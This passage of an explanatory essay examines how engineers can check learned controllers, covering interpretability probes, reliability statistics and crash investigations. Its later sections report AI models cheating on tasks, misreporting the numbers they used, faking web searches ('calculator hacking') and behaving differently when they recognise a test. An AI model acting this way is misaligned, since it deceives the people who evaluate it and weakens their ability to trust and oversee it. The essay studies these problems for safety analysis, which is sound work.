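When the theorem's conditions don't hold, a network can perform very well with a poor model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and random walks. The networks received a start, a destination and the directions so far, and had to predict the next direction.

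Nearly every predicted turn was legal. This is a weaker result than it seems, because a network can often make a legal move with little information about its position. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A player who picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The compression score in the table measures how well it does this. The last columns show how the network performed when the researchers simulated detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones, and it had to continue the route from there.

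| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 directions, so replacing 1 percent of turns would change at least one turn in roughly a third of trips. Since 31 percent of trips failed, the first network probably failed on most trips with a replaced turn.

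Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's directions. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above other streets. Occasional errors did not explain this, because correct directions with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

The map in the main text, however, comes from the network trained on random wanderings, which handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. An incoherent map is therefore not a reliable sign that a network will fail at a given task. The type of training data predicted failure better. The two fragile networks were trained only on efficient trips, which seldom included places an efficient driver would not go. A manufacturer that trains a controller on recordings of expert operators might create the same problem, since experts avoid the states that a hazard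 analysis is about.

The study also tested language models such as GPT-4, which were replaced long ago, so those scores are out of date. Researchers still use the taxi routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests another training method on them because they reveal broken routes that a next-step score does not detect.

### Planets without gravity

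A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. The team then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already represented mass and distance in a usable form should have easily learned to predict the force, which is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

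The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used software to find a formula that fitted these predictions, but it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

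*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how positions were encoded for the network. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a planet's coordinates from the network had an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot compute distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

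They then trained networks on plain numerical coordinates, with noise added to make them more stable. Networks given a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions came to represent the force, as Newton did. The orbits were simpler than in the earlier study, with a single planet and a fixed strength of gravity, but the experiment shows that the original failure was not a general limit of such networks.

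The ellipse-fitting network and the force-based network can both predict an undisturbed orbit, so a hazard analyst could not tell from a record of successful predictions which one was in use. If something knocked the planet off course, the ellipse-fitting network would presumably keep using points from the old orbit for a while, whereas the force-based one would need only the latest positions.

Liu's result also suggests that designers can steer a network towards the process model they want. This would be a step towards building the real system to match its model, as chip makers do. But Liu and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could choose the inputs and the length of the network's memory to suit it. Designers of a controller for a car in traffic would not have that advantage, because nobody has an equation for everything that matters there.

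### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers who have access to a network's internals can look for a variable directly. They fit a probe, a simple and usually linear formula, to predict a variable such as "landed" from the values the network computes internally. If the probe predicts well on new examples, those values contain information about the variable in an easily readable form. For the taxi networks, a probe identified the current intersection 91 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an untrained network.

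The probe correctly read the current location from the network trained on shortest routes in 91 percent of cases, yet that network could seldom recover when a detour changed a turn. The 9 percent of wrong readings are hard to interpret. The network made hardly any illegal turns, so in those cases it either held its location in a form the probe couldn't read or didn't need the exact location to choose a legal turn.

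In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can read several different descriptions of the state from the same network, it cannot show which one the network uses. For example, one of the brake unit's inputs is the switch that senses weight on the wheels, so a probe could probably read "landed" from the raw inputs before the network had processed them, and its success would not be evidence of a process model.

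A causal intervention tests whether the network uses a variable it seems to represent. The researcher changes the internal numbers that seem to stand for the variable, leaves the inputs alone, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the world had changed. If switching "landed" to false makes the network release the brakes during a landing roll, the network uses that information in that situation. If the output stays the same, the network may be relying on another copy of the information or on the wheel speeds.

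Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) apply a demanding version of this test to a network's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces. They split the parameters into many simple pieces, so that each input needs only a few. If the split is right, removing the others should make no difference, so the method tests the split with partial removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a demonstration, the team used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the network involved in predicting emotions, and the network's behaviour changed as they expected.

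Their network was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Size may be less of an obstacle for control engineers, since a network that only controls the brakes could be much smaller than theirs.

### How much of a decision researchers can trace

A probe finds only variables that somebody has thought to look for. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, works backwards from an output. The researchers build a replacement model in which simpler, more readable components stand in for parts of the original network. For a single prompt, they then graph which internal features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They reported that year that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

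That share measures how often researchers felt they understood something. The graph represents whatever the features fail to reproduce as error nodes, and two other scores measure how much of the computation the features cover. The completeness score is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or the input, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the answer. The replacement score is the share of the paths from input to output that run entirely through features. The replacement score is usually harder to keep high. If features account for 90 percent of the influence at each of three steps, completeness is 90 percent, but only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the influence passes through features at every step.

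*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares three kinds of features by these scores on 300 conversations. The kind that scored highest on both reproduced the network's internal numbers slightly less accurately than one of the other two (a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162). No single figure therefore measures how much of a network researchers have explained, and an analyst would have to ask which score a claim refers to.

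A graph can also have a very narrow scope. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators, and each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of the generating process rather than a whole image. A comparable graph for a brake network might explain one internal quantity at one moment of one landing.

A graph can match the network's behaviour and still describe its workings wrongly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, examines the kind of transcoder that Anthropic's replacement model uses. The researchers built a small logical network whose workings they knew, and found that the method could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of direct, one-step connections. The usual preference for explanations with few active features can encourage this. The researchers also found early signs of the problem in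 real language models, where two versions of the method sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour.

This error would be serious for STPA because a process model is an intermediate step between sensor inputs and control actions. If a brake network combined wheel speed and weight on the wheels into a representation of "landed", and braked because of it, the rewritten graph would show each sensor acting directly on the brakes. An analyst would conclude that the network had no entry for "landed" and would never ask what happens when that entry is wrong.

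### What an analyst could write in the box

Suppose researchers did all of this well for the brake network. A probe reads "landed" correctly in each of 3,000 recorded landings, and flipping the variable releases the brakes. The analyst would then have good evidence for writing "landed" in the process-model box. For landings like the recorded ones, the probe's true error rate is below about 0.1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

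The analyst, however, chooses the name in the box. In all 3,000 recordings, "the aircraft has landed" may coincide with "both main wheels are turning fast". The internal variable could then stand for either, and the difference would show only when one is true without the other, for instance if an aircraft first touches down on one wheel. Vafa and colleagues found a case of this in the board game Othello. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it to report the position on the board. It often reported a wrong position that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves and lost others.

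Researchers can look for such differences by testing unusual inputs, but only the inputs they think of. Circuit graphs don't yet extend reliably to new conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues say that when an explanation replaces parts of the network with simpler functions of another kind, it is hard to predict the network's behavior on inputs unlike those studied. They hope that working with the network's actual parameters will help.

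Which variables the network uses can also depend on context. It might rely on "landed" when the runway is dry and on wheel speed alone during a skid, so an intervention in one context doesn't show what the network uses in the other. The brake unit's process model had four yes-or-no variables (landed, skidding, take-off rejected, crew requests braking). They form at most 16 contexts, so flipping each variable in each context takes at most 64 experiments. An engineer could easily run these in simulation and repeat them at many speeds and weights, but the results would cover only those four variables.

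When a network fails, these experiments can help an analyst determine whether the process model or the control algorithm is at fault. For example, researchers could probe the taxi network after a detour to see whether it still encodes the taxi's true location. If it does, the network has the information but doesn't use it properly, which points to the control algorithm. If the encoded location is wrong, the process model is at fault, and better feedback might help.

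Partial coverage limits negative findings much more than positive ones. If researchers discover that a reading of zero wheel speed makes the network register "stopped", the analyst can add a loss scenario even if little else about the network is understood. Failing to find such a link does not justify deleting the scenario, because the link may lie in the part of the network that researchers could not trace. Retraining can invalidate either finding. Richens and colleagues note that a probe fits one network in one setting and may need refitting if the network or setting changes.

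Tracing could also reveal variables missing from the system model. If it showed that a train door controller relied on the colour of the platform, analysts would have a new context variable for the third step.

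## What behavioural tests can show about an unknown control algorithm

Researchers can trace only part of what a network does, so engineers usually rely on testing. They run the controller many times and use a record of its behaviour in place of the control algorithm they cannot read. For the trained brake network, they would simulate or fly thousands of landings and check each time whether the aircraft stopped on the runway.

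### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the network fails on any one landing with probability p, and the landings are independent. The chance of n landings in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 landings without a failure, the bound is about 0.001. One failure among them would raise it to about 0.0016.

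The 95 percent means that a network that fails once in a thousand landings on average would have a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 landings without a failure. It doesn't give the probability that this particular network is that bad. To calculate that, engineers would also need to know how common such networks are.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
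|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail this way.

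### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a faulty program has a failure rate, even though software does not wear out, because its inputs arrive at random and so its errors occur at random too. If the program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). They consider a system that receives ten inputs a second and may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. The program may then fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion (10^15). At that rate, the first failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years to appear with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

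Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more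 likely to make the next one fail. The same would presumably apply to three separately trained brake networks, especially if they were trained on the same data.

With the computing available now, unlike in 1993, a manufacturer could run a million copies of a small network in simulation and collect three billion hours of operation in about four months, even at real-time speed. However, the bound would then hold only for the simulated surroundings.

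### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and what they know before the test can reduce the testing they need. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much, using Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the results. Someone with no prior evidence who sees t₀ hours without a failure should give even odds on another t₀ hours. In the simplest version of their formula, prior evidence counts as b extra hours of clean running, and the chance of surviving a further t hours is

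(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Anyone who wants even odds on a billion more hours, and can test for only a thousand, therefore needs prior evidence worth 999,999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that strong and did not find it. One candidate is the developer's track record. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system has a 92 percent chance of meeting its target. They concluded that combining a good track record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

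How much the test adds depends on how often the faults that engineers still suspect would cause a failure. Suppose they have good reason to be 99 percent sure that a network practically never fails, and assign the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that it fails once in 1,000 landings. A run of 3,000 clean landings cuts that 1 percent to 0.05 percent. If the suspected failure rate is instead once in a million landings, the same test leaves the 1 percent almost unchanged. Testing can thus support a good design argument by ruling out gross faults, but engineers have to rule out the rare ones through the design argument alone.

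That argument is harder to make for a learned controller. Engineers traditionally trust a new design because it follows a well-understood theory, is simple, or differs only slightly from one with a long record. None of these reasons applies well to a retrained network. A closed-loop proof, like those for the racing car, could justify some confidence, at least in surroundings that match the proof's model.

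Engineers can also set a lower reliability target for the controller. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that bars anyone from assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability. Run-time assurance similarly relies on a mechanism outside the controller.

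### What the bound takes for granted

The trials must be drawn from the real conditions of use. Suppose a brake network fails on one icy landing in 50 and never otherwise. At an airline with ice on one landing in 1,000, it fails on average once in 50,000 landings and has a 94 percent chance of getting through 3,000 test landings without a failure. The same network fails on average once in 250 landings at a northern airline with ice on one landing in five. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. New tools also change the conditions, since a language model that becomes able to send email faces decisions that no earlier trial contained.

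The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 landings come from 100 days of testing, and each day's 30 landings all succeed or fail together because of the weather, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 percent. A tool for keeping notes between tasks can link a language model's trials in the same way, because one wrong note may affect many later tasks. New users who all copy the same instructions from one website can also link trials.

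The controller must also stay the same, so retraining restarts the count of clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini note that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. If developers keep retraining a failed network and rerunning the same 3,000 landings until it passes, they have selected it to pass those landings, and its clean record no longer bounds its failure rate on other landings.

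Finally, the bound depends on how reliably the judge recognises failures. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, and if it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind. It is easy to determine whether an aircraft stopped on the runway, but for a language model the judge is often another language model. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an automatic grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. The numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported, but the marks looked like false alarms on a first reading because the model described legitimate solutions. Retraining, new tools or new users can each introduce kinds of failure that a grader was not built to recognise.

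### Forecasting failures from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to satisfy the first assumption directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same check on real traffic and compared the rates. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

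Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model, not to changes in what people asked. As with the racing car's scanner, the main problem was the engineers' description of the surroundings. Williams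 and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one.

Behavioural tests are likely to miss failures that are rare relative to the sample size. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Whether language models can tell a test from real use

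A brake network presumably responds to a landing in the same way whether or not it is being tested. Large language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and may recognise a test. In the first systematic measurement of this ability, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model worked as an agent.

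Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best. They also found two biases in the earlier design. Needham's team had chosen its questions because they worked well on one model, which could lower another model's score by up to 0.08. Models also judged real transcripts partly by which model had written them, and this accounted for 11 percent of the variation in their answers. Biases this large can exceed the differences between models, so small gaps in a ranking are weak evidence of a real difference.

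Ordinary safety tests may be much easier to spot than these scores suggest. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own runs, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned the format, such as an exam-style question. It labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, so starting the simulations from real messages removed nearly all of the difference.

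A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless prompted. Researchers usually check whether it does by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude to show why this method is risky.

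| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Going by the second row alone, the newer model seems less aware of tests. But it may simply mention them less often.

The probes described in the previous section might detect that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. To check, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then applied ten probes and two other families of methods to the model's internal activity before the point where the symbol would appear, and none reliably predicted whether it would. The symbol is an imperfect label for recognition, however. It appeared on nearly every question from one standard exam but on only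 5 percent of prompts from a well-known set of harmful requests, and the model may have recognised some of the other harmful requests as tests without marking them.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The results here conflict. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found internal activity associated with test awareness and strengthened or weakened it. This changed how models responded to safety-related tasks, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers.

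One reason for the conflict may be that a model's behaviour depends on what it treats the test as measuring. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 conference paper, also supports this explanation. It found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its safety.

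Newer models may also react more strongly. In a task that tempted models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

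Developers' own reports do not settle what behavioural tests can show. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

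### Why more trials do not remove the bias

If a controller behaves differently when it recognises a test, the trials are a biased sample of its behaviour. Let q be the share of trials that it recognises, p₁ its failure rate when it takes the situation to be a test, and p₂ its failure rate otherwise. The test then measures

q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

and real use follows the same formula with a different q. Take 99 percent for tests and 5 percent for real use, close to the figures for GPT-5.2, and suppose for illustration that the model never fails when it recognises a test and fails 1 percent of the time otherwise. It would fail once in 10,000 trials and have a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 of them. The engineers would put its failure rate below 0.1 percent, but in real use it would be 0.95 percent. A million trials would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

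The bias can instead make a test overstate the danger, as it did for Hsu and Arnesen's six models. That is less worrying for safety, but engineers need to know the direction of the bias before they can use the result as a bound. Models can also mistake real use for a test, which is relevant to the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which models broke into real systems.

In STPA's terms, "the controller is under test" is a fact about the true state of the world, so analysts could add it to the table of contexts. This would double Thomas's eight rows for the train doors to sixteen. Tests could provide evidence only for the eight rows in which the controller is under test, and evidence for the other eight would have to come from real operation.

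### Testing to find what the model left out

Engineers also test a controller to discover situations that the analysts forgot, and these trials need not be typical. Icy runways, broken sensors and strange instructions are worth trying, because one failure is enough to justify adding a variable or a loss scenario to the analysis. But the share of such trials that fail is a poor guide to the failure rate in service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing of software more as an aid to debugging than as a way to measure dependability.

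Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from simulated conversations with results from a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of these, about as often as a coin toss would, and the simulated conversations did so in 12. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding and fixing faults. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built adversarial tests from the failures. The company reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

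A random sample of real use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by auditing simulated conversations for that model. This is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how many rarer faults such an audit would miss.

Once a dangerous context is known, engineers can combine the two uses. If ice occurs on one landing in 1,000, then 3,000 clean landings on ice show that ice causes at most about one failure per million landings overall. Engineers would need three million ordinary landings to support the same figure. To use the smaller number, they must know how often ice occurs, which they can learn from weather records. If a context is missing from the system model, they have neither tests for it nor its frequency, and only the slower sampling of real use can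 reveal it.

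## Accidents in which the model and the system differed

Sometimes an accident reveals the missing context, and investigators can then compare the analysts' system model with the controller's process model. The system model is recorded in documents from before the accident, such as hazard assessments, test plans and design rules. Evidence of the process model comes from flight recorders, software logs, operators' statements or a language model's written reasoning.

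The controller's process model and the analysts' system model can each be wrong without the other. If a sensor breaks in a way the analysts had planned for, only the process model is wrong. If the analysts missed a hazard, a controller with an accurate process model may still reach it by following their rules. The two errors often occur together, and one may cause the other.

### The pilots Boeing expected

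Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and found in development that they pushed the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop the movement with their trim switches, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

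A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights the left angle-of-attack sensor read higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second. MCAS's process model therefore contained a false value, much as the Mars Polar Lander's did. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger.

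Boeing's list of hazards included MCAS moving the stabilizer as far as it could when it should not have moved it at all. Boeing rated this hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, correct it at once, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The procedure includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing could therefore have truthfully claimed to have considered this hazard, but the claim would not have made the aircraft any safer.

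Boeing also tested the assumptions in a simulator, where the stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it. Pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and they felt the forces on the control column increase. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters that this was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator", according to the Daily Herald.

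A single hazard covered both a quiet cockpit and one with several alarms, and Boeing had tested only the quiet one. Thomas's train table had a similar gap, with a single row covering both a clear doorway and one with a person in it.

It is harder to establish what the pilots believed. In the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement with the trim switches, though not fully towards the end, so they had evidently noticed the problem. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data are consistent with the crew having used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS made one more movement.

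That crew seems to have identified the right procedure and still lost the aircraft, so misunderstanding by the pilots is at best part of the explanation. The clearer error was in Boeing's description of the pilots' control algorithm, meaning what they would do and how quickly. Studies of nuclear crews had already shown how much trained operators differ in an emergency.

As early as 1996, an FAA team wrote that secondary warnings can make it hard for a crew to work out what has failed. In 2002 a joint FAA and industry study found no method for estimating the likelihood of human error with a particular design, and called for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses. After the Air France crash of 2009, French investigators concluded that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated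 the simulator assessment and left the rating unchanged.

The most specific evidence came from the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, shaking control column and repeated nose-down movements. The crew worked through three checklists and set the trim switches to cutout. When they turned the switches back, the problem returned, so they set them to cutout again, trimmed by hand and landed. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

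The NTSB based its findings on preliminary information because Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations. It recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to use them. In effect, the NTSB asked for validation of the part of the system model that describes pilots, who are controllers that nobody designed.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

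On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 34 metres. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

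The system first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. The changes caused more trouble than any one wrong label. To predict where something is going, software needs its position at several moments. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it did not register that she was moving into the car's path. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s she would have covered almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, and even a crude record of her positions would have shown which way she was heading. With 1.5 seconds left before the crash, the system planned to steer around her as if she were stationary.

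The process model misclassified the pedestrian and was wrong about whether she was moving. The system model also had a gap. According to Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that Uber had not programmed the car to react to people who cross outside a crosswalk. A correct label might therefore not have been enough, because the software would still have had no basis for predicting that a pedestrian at that spot would step into its lane. The unsafe control action "the car does not brake when a person is crossing its lane" would have covered this case, but adding "at a crosswalk" would have excluded it.

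Uber's other wrong assumption was that its employee, the operator in the driver's seat, would be ready to take over. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Its design did not allow emergency braking merely to soften an impact it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator to act. She had been looking at her phone since about six seconds before impact, and looked up one second before it. According to *Blind Spot*, the system alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

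About 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 40 mph (64 km/h) and was about 21 metres from her. If the brakes had immediately begun slowing it at 6 m/s², it would have hit her at about 29 km/h instead of 63 km/h. People survive impacts at that lower speed far more often.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off while its system was driving. These worked much like run-time assurance, since they were simpler than Uber's software and did not depend on it to recognise danger. The NTSB found that disabling them without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection, and that Uber had not adequately recognised how people's attention drifts when they supervise automation. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. A reader interested in system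 models might instead call the risk assessment the main cause and the distraction a contributing factor, because the design depended on an attentive operator and Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Uber could have learned of the crossing hazard by visiting the site. A decorative brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, and four signs prohibited crossing there, so someone had already thought people might try. The car was on its second loop of a fixed 11.2-mile test route, so the company knew which streets to inspect. An engineer who validated the model against accident records alone would have found nothing wrong with it, because the stretch had no pedestrian deaths or injuries in its ten-year crash history.

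Fortune (2019) reported that Uber revised its software after the crash and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is a reasonable check on the repair, but the engineers knew which crash they were fixing, so it is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### A collision the car took for a side impact

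On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then pulled over towards the edge of the road, dragging her about six metres underneath it (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that before the first collision the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. The failure came afterwards. According to the IoT M2M Council, an industry group, the taxi classified its collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), the system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part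 of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's position.

These are all errors in the process model. If the taxi had registered a frontal collision, it would presumably have stayed where it was. But the design included a rule to pull over after a side impact, which assumed that the car could distinguish between types of collision and that moving after a side impact was safe. The first assumption was false that evening. The second can be false even when the car classifies the collision correctly, because someone hit in a side impact can also end up beneath the car.

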